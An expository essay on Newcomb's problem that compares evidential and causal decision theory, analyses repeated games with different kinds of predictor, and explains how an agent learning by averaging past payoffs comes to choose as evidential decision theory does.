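# Acting on a correlation learned from one's own past outcomes in repeated Newcomb games

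## What is a predictor game, and how do the two decision theories differ?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice, then puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing or leaves that box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right.

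| | Opaque box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers mostly discuss a single round of the game. An agent that plays many rounds can notice from its past choices that taking one box correlates with a full box, and taking both with an empty one. Whether it should act on that correlation depends on how to evaluate a choice, and the two leading theories disagree about this even for one round.

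Many details of the story are not essential to the problem. In Nozick's original, both boxes were opaque and the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor, whereas *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) puts the figure at 90 percent. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) simplifies the story further. The agent can take or leave a thousand, and may also receive a million, but nothing the agent does now affects whether the million comes. That depends on some process whose outcome could warrant a prediction of the agent's choice. Nobody has to form a belief about the agent, so a computer that sends a pulse of current to a money-dispensing machine would be enough. The process could even run after the choice, as long as the choice had no effect on it.

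### The dominance argument

The argument for two-boxing is that it brings $1,000 more than one-boxing whether or not the million is in the box. If the million is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. Decision theorists say that an option *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and it seems obvious that one should take a dominant option.

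A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing, so the agent knows without asking what a fully informed adviser would recommend.

But dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing.

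Both camps accept this but disagree about what "independent" means. The content of the opaque box is *causally* independent of the choice, because nothing the agent does now can change it, but not *probabilistically* independent, because a full box is far more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Someone who requires only causal independence will accept the dominance argument, while someone who requires probabilistic independence will think that the two-boxer has repeated the student's mistake.

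### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) goes back to Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A, Sᵢ)

A is an act, such as one-boxing. The Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true; in Newcomb's problem they are "the box is full" and "the box is empty". P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for the state Sᵢ given that it does A. The utility u(A, Sᵢ) is how much the agent values the result of doing A in that state, and for simplicity it can equal the number of dollars. Σᵢ means adding up the products for all the states. V(A) is therefore an average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability given the act. Jeffrey, in the chapter *Decision*, calls V(A) the act's desirability and applies the concept to any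 proposition, not only to acts. For example, one can prefer a sunny day to a rainy one without controlling the weather.

With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, Schmidtz and Wright get

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

and an agent that follows EDT takes one box.

It would do so with a far worse predictor. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 plus the thousand that comes in any case. One-boxing is ahead when

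(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

which means when p is above 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If each extra dollar matters less to an agent the more it has, r is somewhat larger than 0.001 and the threshold creeps up.

Accuracy need not be the same for both acts, and Lewis allows for this by averaging the two figures. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, has a form of the condition that is handier for an agent working from memory: EDT favours one-boxing when

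P(full | one-boxing) − P(full | two-boxing) > 0.001

Which choice has the higher expected payoff depends only on how much more likely the box is to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Suppose those probabilities are 30 percent and 29 percent. The predictor is wrong about most one-boxers, but one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $300,000 compared with $291,000.

EDT needs the probability that the box is full given each act, which can differ from the probability that a forecast is correct. According to Schmidtz and Wright, Isaac Levi noticed in 1975 that "right 90 percent of the time" most naturally means that 90 percent of the *forecasts* of one-boxing come true, which doesn't imply that 90 percent of *one-boxers* find a million. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10 of 1,000 players and two-boxing for the other 990, and 90 percent of each group act as forecast.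 Then 9 + 99 = 108 players take one box, and only 9 of them, about 8 percent, find the million. Of the 892 two-boxers, one finds it. EDT still favours one-boxing, with an expected payoff of about $83,000 against $2,100 for two-boxing, but an agent that used 0.9 as the probability of finding the million given one-boxing would overvalue one-boxing more than tenfold.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. It comes in several versions, which agree in ordinary cases. The simplest to write down is the one that David Lewis published in 1981, building on the same idea as an earlier formula by Brian Skyrms:

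U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × u(A, Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. P(Kᵢ) is the agent's probability for that account, and u(A, Kᵢ) is the utility of doing A if the account is true. Unlike the probabilities in EDT, P(Kᵢ) is not conditional on the act. The agent uses the same weights for every option because it cannot influence which hypothesis is true.

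In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter: the box is full whatever I do, and the box is empty whatever I do. Let q be the probability that it is full. Then

U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

An agent who is 90 percent sure the box is full compares $900,000 from one-boxing with $901,000 from two-boxing. An agent who is 99 percent sure it is empty compares $10,000 with $11,000. Two-boxing is always ahead by $1,000, and the predictor's accuracy is not part of the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel held that this remains so even when the prediction is certain to be correct. Nozick favoured two-boxing in the ordinary case but found one-boxing compelling if the predictor is never wrong.

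A causal decision theorist can accept all this without making the student's mistake. One of the Kᵢ is the hypothesis that studying would raise the student's chance of passing, and if he believes it, that increase counts in favor of studying. The two theories agree about the exam because studying is evidence that he will pass precisely by helping him pass.

The earliest statement of a causal formula, a 1972 letter published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, contains the main argument for ignoring evidence that an act provides about states it does not affect. A person deliberating wants to compare what will happen if he does one thing with what would happen if he did another. An act can be a sign of a good state without helping to bring that state about, and Stalnaker thought that "only an ostrich" would count the sign as a reason to act. He also accepted an odd-looking consequence.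 After taking both boxes, he would bet that he was not getting the million, but if he had taken one, he would have bet that he was. He saw no cause for regret in this, since choosing differently could have changed only the fair betting odds. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, objected more bluntly that EDT amounts to "managing the news".

One-boxers know that their choice does not change what is in the boxes. Lewis, a firm two-boxer, described the disagreement as being between two kinds of "if". The one-boxer thinks, "If I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not." The two-boxer thinks, "If I took only one, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both." When the predictor is good, each is entitled to believe both sentences. They disagree about which sentence should guide the choice, and about whether it matters at all that one-boxers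 usually end up richer.

### Correlation, causation and common causes

One of the simplest cases of evidence without influence is a coin example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. Heads on the next toss now seems more likely than before, because the first toss gives evidence about the coin's bias, even though it has no effect on the second toss.

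An act can be correlated with a state because the act affects the state, as when studying leads to passing. The state can also affect the act, or both can be effects of a *common cause*. The standard example of the last case is a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in the 1950s. It holds that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop the disease. The hypothesis is false, but it shows how a common cause can produce a correlation.

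Jeffrey puts numbers on it. A smoker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he has the bad form of the gene. People with the bad form keep smoking with probability 0.9, and people with the good form with probability 0.5. Whether or not they smoke, people with the bad form get cancer with probability 0.2, and people with the good form with probability 0.01. The smoker's probability of cancer is therefore about 9.3 percent given that he continues and 2.5 percent given that he quits. This gap looks like an excellent reason to quit, but it exists only because people who continue are more likely to have the bad form (about 44 percent of them do, against 8 percent of quitters). Once one knows which form a person has, his smoking gives no further information about his risk. Philosophers say that the gene *screens off* smoking from cancer.

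A causal decision theorist who believed Fisher and enjoyed smoking would keep smoking. The EDT formula favours quitting if he uses 9.3 and 2.5 percent unadjusted and cares enough about avoiding cancer. But evidential decision theorists dispute that those are the right numbers for someone who knows his own desires.

The usual version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before. The state of the brain causes both the forecast, which determines what is in the box, and the agent's choice the next morning. The choice and the content of the box are therefore correlated, perhaps very strongly, but the choice does not influence what is in the box.

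### An agent that has only its record

All of these calculations start from probabilities that the puzzle's author gives the agent. An agent in the middle of a long series of games needs another source for them. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, comes close to this situation. His narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time he opened the opaque box, he found a note in which a "Professor Laplace" had correctly predicted his choice. Leslie thinks the narrator should take only the opaque box.

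Without the notes, the agent has only its *record*, which consists of its past choices and the payoff that followed each. Each payoff shows whether the box was full, because each of the four possible amounts appears in only one cell of the table. Suppose the agent found the million in 45 of the 50 games in which it one-boxed and in 5 of the 50 in which it two-boxed. The difference between the two frequencies, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, is the *learned correlation*, and it is 800 times the gap that EDT requires.

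The EDT formula needs the probability that the box is full given *this* choice. The frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 are only evidence about that probability, because they come from fifty old choices of each kind, which may have been made in other moods or for other reasons. Putting them straight into the formula and taking one box assumes that they also hold for this choice.

The record also does not show what causes the correlation. Nozick could stipulate that the choice has no influence on the box, but the agent cannot infer this from a list of payoffs. Stalnaker imagined a smoker in a similar position, who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that the two are merely correlated. The smoker must weigh both possibilities in deciding what would happen if he smoked. Schmidtz and Wright say that if they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they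 would take one box, because they could not rule out that the choice makes a difference. If they could see into the opaque box, they would take both.

Suppose an agent has only the record of its past choices and outcomes. We then need to ask how it learns the correlation between its choices and the contents of the box, when that correlation is evidence about the next box, and whether either decision theory permits the agent to act on it.

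## What changes when the game is played many times?

When an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, its choice in one round may or may not affect the boxes in later rounds. The original problem has only one round and doesn't specify this, so "repeated Newcomb's problem" can mean several different games.

The case for one-boxing differs greatly between versions of the repeated game, even though an onlooker could see much the same results in all of them. One-boxing usually brings a million, and two-boxing usually brings a thousand. A *past-play predictor* bases its forecast on what the agent did in earlier rounds, so each choice helps determine what later boxes contain. In a *fixed-in-advance game*, the predictor makes every forecast before the first round. The agent remembers each box it has opened but cannot change what is in later ones. In a third version, the agent forgets each round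 before the next one begins.

### A predictor that copies the last choice

The simplest past-play predictor fills the box exactly when the agent one-boxed in the previous round. An agent that knows this rule knows that its last choice determined what is in the current box and that its current choice will determine what is in the next one. One-boxing gives up $1,000 now to put $1,000,000 in the next box, which two-boxing would leave empty.

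The agent may care less about money that comes later. Let its *discount factor* δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next round. One-boxing is better when

δ × $1,000,000 > $1,000

which means when δ is above 0.001. The agent should one-box as long as a dollar next round is worth more than a tenth of a cent to it today.

This is a causal argument, so a follower of CDT can accept all of it. EDT recommends the same choice, just as both theories recommend studying for an exam. Neither recommendation depends on treating one-boxing as a sign of what is in the present box, because an agent that remembers one-boxing last time already knows the box contains a million.

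The agent doesn't need to know what it will do next round either, because one-boxers and two-boxers both take the opaque box. If it one-boxes now, it will get the million next round whatever it chooses then. Without discounting, its total winnings are therefore whatever was in the opaque box in the first round, plus $1,000 for every round of two-boxing, plus $1,000,000 for every round of one-boxing before the last.

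The argument also works for predictors with longer memories. Suppose the chance that the predictor fills the box equals the share of the last ten rounds in which the agent one-boxed. One-boxing today then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting the million in each of the next ten rounds, so the total expected gain is still $1,000,000 before discounting.

### The last round

If the series has a known end, the agent should two-box in the last round, because there is no later box to fill. Over 100 rounds that start with a full box, an agent that always one-boxes gets $100,000,000. One that one-boxes 99 times and then two-boxes gets $100,001,000. One that always two-boxes gets $1,100,000, most of it from the first round.

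A reader who knows some game theory may expect the last round to undermine all the earlier ones, as it does in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two rational players know they will play exactly 100 times. Both will defect in round 100, since they have no future cooperation to protect. Cooperating in round 99 then cannot win any cooperation in round 100, so they will defect in round 99 as well, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn accepts its logic, but two people who defect against each other for a hundred rounds seem to him plainly silly, and he considers it a scandal that nobody has a fully rational argument for cooperating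 in the repeated game.

Backward induction requires an opponent who looks ahead. A human player has no reason to reward cooperation in round 99 if she is going to defect in round 100 anyway. The copying predictor, however, fills the box in round 100 if the agent one-boxed in round 99, even if the agent is certain to take both boxes in round 100. Having a last round therefore changes only the agent's choice in that round.

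A predictor with a very long memory slightly lengthens the run of two-boxing at the end of the game. If it looks at the share of one-boxing in the last 2,500 rounds, each act of one-boxing adds only $400 to the expected content of each later box. That comes to $800 with two rounds to come, which is less than the $1,000 the agent gives up by one-boxing, and $1,200 with three to come. An agent that doesn't discount future money should therefore two-box in the last three rounds and one-box in every earlier round.

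Often the agent won't know which round is the last, and its discount factor can then represent the probability of another round. Spohn finds this reading implausible for the prisoner's dilemma because it leaves some chance of any number of rounds, however large. Real people can be sure that they will play at most, say, a million times, and he thinks a known maximum turns the game back into a finite one. This is a good objection when both players look ahead, but it makes little difference against a copying predictor. The agent then needs only a chance greater than 1 in 1,000 of one more round, or a slightly higher chance if it also prefers money sooner.

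### Newcomb's problem as a prisoner's dilemma

*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2005) argues that much of the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers comes from confusing a single game with a repeated one. The argument starts from Lewis's 1979 comparison between Newcomb's problem and the prisoners' dilemma. Two prisoners can each take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Each prisoner then faces the payoffs in the Newcomb table, with the other prisoner in the predictor's place. Leaving the thousand is cooperation, and it corresponds to one-boxing.

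Schmidt-Petri then applies game theorists' results for the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem. A player should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in an indefinitely repeated one, so an agent should take both boxes in a single Newcomb problem and one box in the indefinitely repeated version. On this view, causal decision theorists are right about the single game and one-boxers are right about the repeated one. This would explain why both answers look plausible, since Nozick's description doesn't make clear which game he meant.

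Lewis's payoffs show why repetition can support cooperation. Suppose each prisoner cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Permanent cooperation is worth

$1,000,000 / (1 − δ)

to each of them. A prisoner who starts defecting gets $1,001,000 at once and then $1,000 in every later round, which is worth

$1,001,000 + $1,000 × δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.001 or more. The threshold is the same as for the copying predictor, because an agent that starts two-boxing against that predictor gets the same series of payoffs.

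But game theory doesn't show that players of the repeated game must cooperate. The folk theorems Spohn mentions show that the infinitely repeated dilemma has infinitely many more or less cooperative *equilibria*, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium too. One-boxing pays in a repeated game only if later forecasts respond to earlier choices. If the predictor were going to leave every box empty whatever the agent did, one-boxing would never pay, however long the game lasted.

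One can also object that the predictor isn't a player. Each prisoner wants money and is tempted to defect, but Nozick's story gives the predictor no payoff from either filling the box or leaving it empty. Lewis's comparison doesn't supply one either. He argued that a prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, which doesn't imply that every Newcomb problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Badici defends the idea that two Newcomb problems side by side can count as a strategic game. This is reasonable, but both agents in that pair have payoffs, and a lone predictor has none.

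One could assign payoffs to the predictor. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, concludes that this works for some versions of the problem and not for others. It works if two-boxing and a forecast of two-boxing form an equilibrium, but both the agent and the predictor would prefer one-boxing and a forecast of one-boxing. A predictor that wants only to be right doesn't qualify, because it has no preference between these two outcomes.

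One-boxing can still be stable with a predictor of this kind. Suppose the predictor gets one point for each correct forecast and copies the agent's last choice, while the agent always one-boxes. After the first round, the predictor is always right and the agent always finds a million. In a game without a known end, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, as long as the agent's discount factor is above 0.001. So the objection shows that the game need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't refute the advice to one-box against a past-play predictor. That advice holds even if the predictor is a machine with no preferences, because it follows from the agent's payoffs and the copying rule.

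The objection is stronger against another part of Schmidt-Petri's argument, which tries to explain the predictor's accuracy. Schmidt-Petri argues that because the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, two players who both maximise their payoffs will behave alike, so it is unsurprising that the forecast matches the choice. But this assumes that the predictor has payoffs like the agent's. Even if it does, the argument explains only correct forecasts of two-boxing, since both players would defect in the single game. It doesn't explain how Nozick's predictor also recognises the people who one-box.

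I also expect many one-boxers to reject the diagnosis. Some people may well imagine a long series when they hear the story, but the EDT calculation favours one-boxing even when the game is played only once.

### Forecasts made before the first round

Suppose the predictor fills some of 100 opaque boxes and leaves the others empty before the agent starts opening them, one a day. To do this well, the predictor has to foresee how the agent will react to what it finds, since finding a million on the first day may affect its choice on the second. The predictor can forecast the first choice and decide whether to fill the first box, then forecast the second choice given that result, and so on through the last box.

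Once the boxes are ready, the agent's total winnings are

$1,000,000 × F + $1,000 × T

where F is the number of full boxes and T is the number of rounds in which it takes both. The agent can change T but not F. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing in every round, and the discount factor is irrelevant because one-boxing today buys nothing tomorrow.

The agent can still learn. By day 50 it may have found a million on nearly every day it one-boxed and on almost none of the others. If that pattern is evidence about the next box, EDT recommends one-boxing for its usual reason. The two theories then disagree as they do about a single round, except that the agent now takes its probabilities from its record. The fixed-in-advance game is the best test of whether a learned correlation is a reason to act, because the agent can learn from past rounds but can't affect the contents of later boxes by one-boxing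 now.

The agent's choices can't affect the forecasts if the predictor makes them all before the first round. Suppose the predictor instead scans the agent's brain every night and never looks at its past choices. One-boxing on Monday might strengthen a habit that the scan picks up that night. If this raises the chance of a full box on Tuesday by more than a tenth of a percentage point, one-boxing on Monday is worth giving up the $1,000 for an agent that values future money as much as present money. A causal decision theorist could then one-box to become the kind of agent for whom the predictor fills the box.

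Spohn accepts two-boxing in a single game, but thinks a causal decision theorist can one-box in the repeated game for a different reason. An agent thinking about a later round can expect its choice and the forecast to go together, but when that round arrives, it must treat the forecast as independent of its choice. The passage of time alone therefore leads it to make choices that look bad from its earlier point of view. Spohn regards this as a trap, and proposes that a rational agent who sees it should raise the utility of later one-boxing to match what one-boxing was worth from the earlier point of view.

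Because this proposal relies on an expected correlation, it might apply even when no choice affects a later box. Spohn presents it as tentative and says the formal work still needs doing. I think it also shares a problem he sees in having an authority punish defectors. He says this avoids the prisoner's dilemma without solving it, because the punishments change the players' utilities. The agent in his own proposal also changes its utilities, though no outside authority imposes the change. The proposal gives no causal reason to one-box to an agent that still cares only about dollars.

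### Play without memory

An agent that loses its memory between rounds cannot learn a correlation from its past outcomes, so it enters the hundredth round with the beliefs it had in the first. An onlooker could record every choice and payoff, but those notes could affect the agent's beliefs only if the agent saw them.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells compares long-run earnings on the assumption that the agent's memory is erased and that it always believes it is making a one-off decision. The second condition is necessary because a forgetful agent that knew about the copying predictor would otherwise still one-box, expecting to receive the million next round even though it would no longer remember why. Under both conditions, the agent can't learn from earlier rounds or plan for later ones, so it faces a one-shot Newcomb problem each time.

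### Telling the games apart from the record

Even an agent with a record of past outcomes may not know what kind of predictor it faces, and the learned correlation can be a poor guide to this. Suppose the predictor copies the agent's last choice, and the opaque box is full in the first round. The agent one-boxes for 50 rounds and then two-boxes for 50. It finds the million every time it one-boxes and only once when it two-boxes, so the learned correlation is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. This is almost the same as the correlation of 1 it would learn with a predictor that perfectly forecasts the present choice.

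Suppose the agent instead alternates, starting with one-boxing. Except in the first round, it finds an empty box whenever it one-boxes and a full one whenever it two-boxes. The learned correlation becomes 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. The predictor follows the same rule as before, and only the order of the agent's choices has changed. In the first record, the correlation between the choice and the present box was high because the agent usually repeated its choice from the day before.

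The agent should therefore look at the rounds in which it switched. A predictor that copies the agent's last choice is always wrong on those rounds, so the agent gets $1,001,000 when it switches to two-boxing and nothing when it switches to one-boxing. If the predictor is good at forecasting the present choice, switching to two-boxing will usually bring $1,000 and switching to one-boxing will usually bring $1,000,000.

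| Game | Does the agent remember? | Does its choice affect later boxes? | What happens when it switches? | What does CDT recommend if the agent knows the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor copies the last choice | Yes | Yes, the next box | The forecast is wrong | One-boxing, except in a known last round |
| Fixed in advance, with a good forecaster | Yes | No | The forecast is usually right | Two-boxing |
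| Memory erased, each choice believed one-off | No | Not as far as the agent believes | The agent cannot compare rounds | Two-boxing |

A few switches can be enough for the agent to tell a perfect copier from a forecaster that is right 90 percent of the time, independently in each round. On a switch round, the copier is certain to be wrong and the forecaster has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, so a wrong forecast favours the copier by 10 to 1. Three wrong forecasts in three switches favour the copier by 1,000 to 1. A single correct forecast on a switch round rules out the perfect copier.

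Other past-play predictors are harder to detect. One that predicts the agent's most common choice in the last ten rounds will keep making mistakes for several rounds after a lasting switch, so the agent also has to check the rounds after the switch. One that looks for patterns could learn that the agent alternates and then forecast every switch correctly. The agent can guard against this by switching at irregular times, perhaps by tossing a coin. If the forecasts are still right, the predictor must be using something other than past play. If they are wrong, the predictor need not be a copier. One that knows only the agent's *policy*, its probability of taking each act, will also miss many random switches, but its mistakes won't systematically match the agent's previous choice.

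The agent cannot tell when the predictor made its forecasts, even from a long run of correct ones on switch rounds. The predictor might have prepared all the boxes before the first round, or scanned the agent the night before each round. To know that it is in a fixed-in-advance game, the agent needs information about how the boxes are filled as well as its record of what was in them.

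## How does an agent learn which choice pays?

An agent can learn to take one box without knowing how the predictor fills the boxes. It only has to notice which act has usually come before a large payoff and repeat that act. Psychologists call this rule the *law of effect*, a term from Edward Thorndike, who watched animals learn to escape from puzzle boxes in the late nineteenth century.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can follow the rule by keeping two numbers: its average payoff after one-boxing and its average payoff after two-boxing. In most rounds it takes the act with the higher average. Now and then it tries the other one, in case its average for that act is misleading. After each round it updates the average for the act it took:

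new average = old average + (payoff − old average) / n

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken that act, including this one. Suppose one-boxing has averaged $900,000 over 50 rounds, and the agent then one-boxes and finds nothing. The average for one-boxing falls by 1/51 of $900,000, to about $882,000. The average for two-boxing does not change.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a broad family of such learners, called value-based. A value-based learner estimates what each act is worth and uses a separate rule to turn the estimates into choices. Under one common rule, *ε-greedy*, an agent with two acts available takes the one with the higher estimate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε (for example, 0.1).

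### The averages after 100 rounds

The earlier record of 100 games could have come from play against an act predictor, one that forecasts the act itself, that was right 90 percent of the time. With the payoffs added up, it looks like this:

| | Times taken | Full boxes | Total payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 50 | 45 | $45,000,000 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxing | 50 | 5 | $5,050,000 | $101,000 |

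The two averages are the same figures that Schmidtz and Wright got from the EDT formula when they assumed 90 percent accuracy. This agent got them just by averaging its winnings, without assuming anything about accuracy.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that the agreement is general: an agent that follows the law of effect in a series of similar Newcomb-like problems ends up choosing as EDT does. He calls the result "trivial to prove", and the reasoning is indeed short. Take all the rounds in which the agent did A, and let f(Sᵢ | A) be the share of them in which the state was Sᵢ. Then

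average payoff after A = Σᵢ f(Sᵢ | A) × u(A, Sᵢ)

The average payoff from doing A is the EDT formula with observed frequencies in place of probabilities. If the probability of each state given A is the same in every round, and the agent keeps doing A indefinitely, the law of large numbers implies that the frequencies approach those probabilities. The average therefore approaches V(A), the expected payoff conditional on doing A. An agent that takes the act with the higher average then takes the act with the higher V.

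This argument doesn't depend on why full boxes are correlated with one-boxing. The averages would be the same whether the choice caused the box to be filled or a brain state detected by a scan led to both.

Experience seems unable to settle anything between decision theories, because an agent that took one box never sees what it would have received from taking two. It therefore cannot check a claim about what would have happened. Oesterheld starts from this difficulty and points out that the law of effect avoids it, because the agent uses only payoffs it has received. The payoffs can also be ones that other agents received. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a 2023 work on causal diagrams of decision problems, notes that one can estimate the quantity EDT maximises by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording each one's choice and payoff. An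 agent with a record of its own choices and payoffs can do the same, treating its earlier selves as the similar agents.

A different learner could reach the opposite conclusion from the same 100 rounds. Each payoff reveals whether the box was full, so an agent that assumes the contents would have been the same either way can work out what the other act would have paid. The box was full in 50 rounds, so if the agent credits both acts in every round, one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing averages $501,000. CDT assigns these same values when the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the general point that two-boxing will always look better to an agent that compares its winnings with this counterfactual payoff. It draws a parallel with the smoking example, in which an agent that learns only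 from what happened will learn not to smoke, while one that also learns from what would have happened will learn to smoke.

The law of effect leads to EDT because of which payoffs the agent counts. The counterfactual learner must also assume that its choice made no difference to the box, which it can't learn from a list of payoffs. But the two learners can still agree about what to expect. Oesterheld (2019) observes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that a causal decision theorist who has just asked for both boxes also expects to get only about $1,000.

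### How long a record does the agent need?

Fifty trials of each act are plenty when the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. The learned correlation is 0.8, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.06. EDT recommends one-boxing when the correlation is above 0.001, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.8 and that threshold.

The agent learns much more slowly with a weak predictor. A predictor that is right 51 percent of the time produces a true correlation of 0.02, twenty times the 0.001 needed for EDT to recommend one-boxing. But the agent needs about 5,500 trials of each act before the difference between 0.02 and 0.001 is twice the standard error. If the predictor is right 50.1 percent of the time, the agent needs about two million trials of each act. EDT recommends one-boxing even against a predictor barely better than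 a coin toss, but an agent that has to discover the predictor's accuracy for itself might never find this out.

An agent can also start with a *prior*, a spread of probabilities over the possible answers before any evidence comes in, and revise it by Bayes's rule. Suppose it begins by treating every value of P(full | one-boxing) between 0 and 1 as equally likely, does the same for two-boxing, and treats the two as unrelated. After n trials of an act with k full boxes, its probability that the next box is full given that act is

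(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For the 100-round record, this gives a probability of a full box of 46/52 (about 0.885) after one-boxing and 6/52 (about 0.115) after two-boxing. The expected payoffs are about $885,000 and $116,000. The prior pulls both probabilities slightly towards one half, but its influence fades as the record grows. After 1,000 trials with 900 full boxes, the probability is 0.899.

### Which past rounds are similar?

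Under Oesterheld's rule, the agent does what has worked in past problems "of a similar structure". Against an act predictor with a fixed accuracy, every round is similar. Bell and colleagues note that if the agent also cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, the game is an ordinary *Markov decision process*, in which the chances of each outcome depend only on the present situation and the act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the agent is in effect choosing between two slot machines. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, while two-boxing pays $1,001,000 one time in ten and otherwise $1,000.

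The predictor that copies the agent's last choice fills the box only after the agent one-boxes. An agent could account for this by keeping separate averages for rounds that follow one-boxing and rounds that follow two-boxing. After one-boxing, taking one box would average $1,000,000 and taking both would average $1,001,000. After two-boxing, the averages would be $0 and $1,000. Two-boxing has the higher average in both cases, so the agent would settle into it and earn $1,000 a round, whereas steady one-boxing would earn $1,000,000 a round.

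This agent has sorted its rounds correctly but judged each act only by the payoff in the same round. To learn from its record that one-boxing pays against a copier, it must credit each act with some of the money that comes later. Many learning algorithms do this by adding a discounted estimate of future payoffs to the current payoff.

Rounds can also stop being similar. Suppose the predictor breaks down after the 100-round record and leaves every box empty from then on. The agent's average for one-boxing starts at $900,000 over 50 trials. If it doesn't explore, it will open 396 empty boxes before that average drops below $101,000 and it switches to two-boxing. An agent that gives recent rounds more weight reacts faster. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, it switches after 21 empty boxes. But its estimate never settles, because a few unlucky rounds can always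 shift it.

In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, Gallistel asks whether animals learn in this way. If the consequences of past behaviour change an animal's policy directly, the animal has to find a new policy by trial and error, and will adjust slowly when its surroundings change abruptly. If it instead uses those consequences as information about the state of the world, it can adjust as abruptly as the world changes. Likewise, an agent that initially gave a breakdown a 1 percent chance would put the odds at about 10 to 1 in favour of one after three empty boxes in a row. It could do this only because it had considered how the boxes come to be full, which an agent that keeps two averages never does.

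### Bad luck on the first try

An agent can rely on the law of large numbers only if it keeps trying both acts. A learner that tries each act once, then always takes the one with the higher average, can get stuck on two-boxing. Against the 90 percent predictor, there is a 10 percent chance that its one trial of one-boxing finds an empty box, which leaves its average for one-boxing at $0. Two-boxing always brings at least $1,000, so the agent two-boxes forever. It then earns $101,000 a round on average, $799,000 less than it would by one-boxing.

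An agent that overestimates two-boxing soon corrects the mistake. The trial of two-boxing also has a 10 percent chance of finding a full box and bringing $1,001,000. The agent then prefers two-boxing, even if one-boxing brought a million, but it soon finds an empty box. That round cuts the average for two-boxing to $501,000, and the agent goes back to one-boxing. An agent tests an option it overestimates by choosing it, but it avoids an option it underestimates and so never collects the evidence that would raise the estimate.

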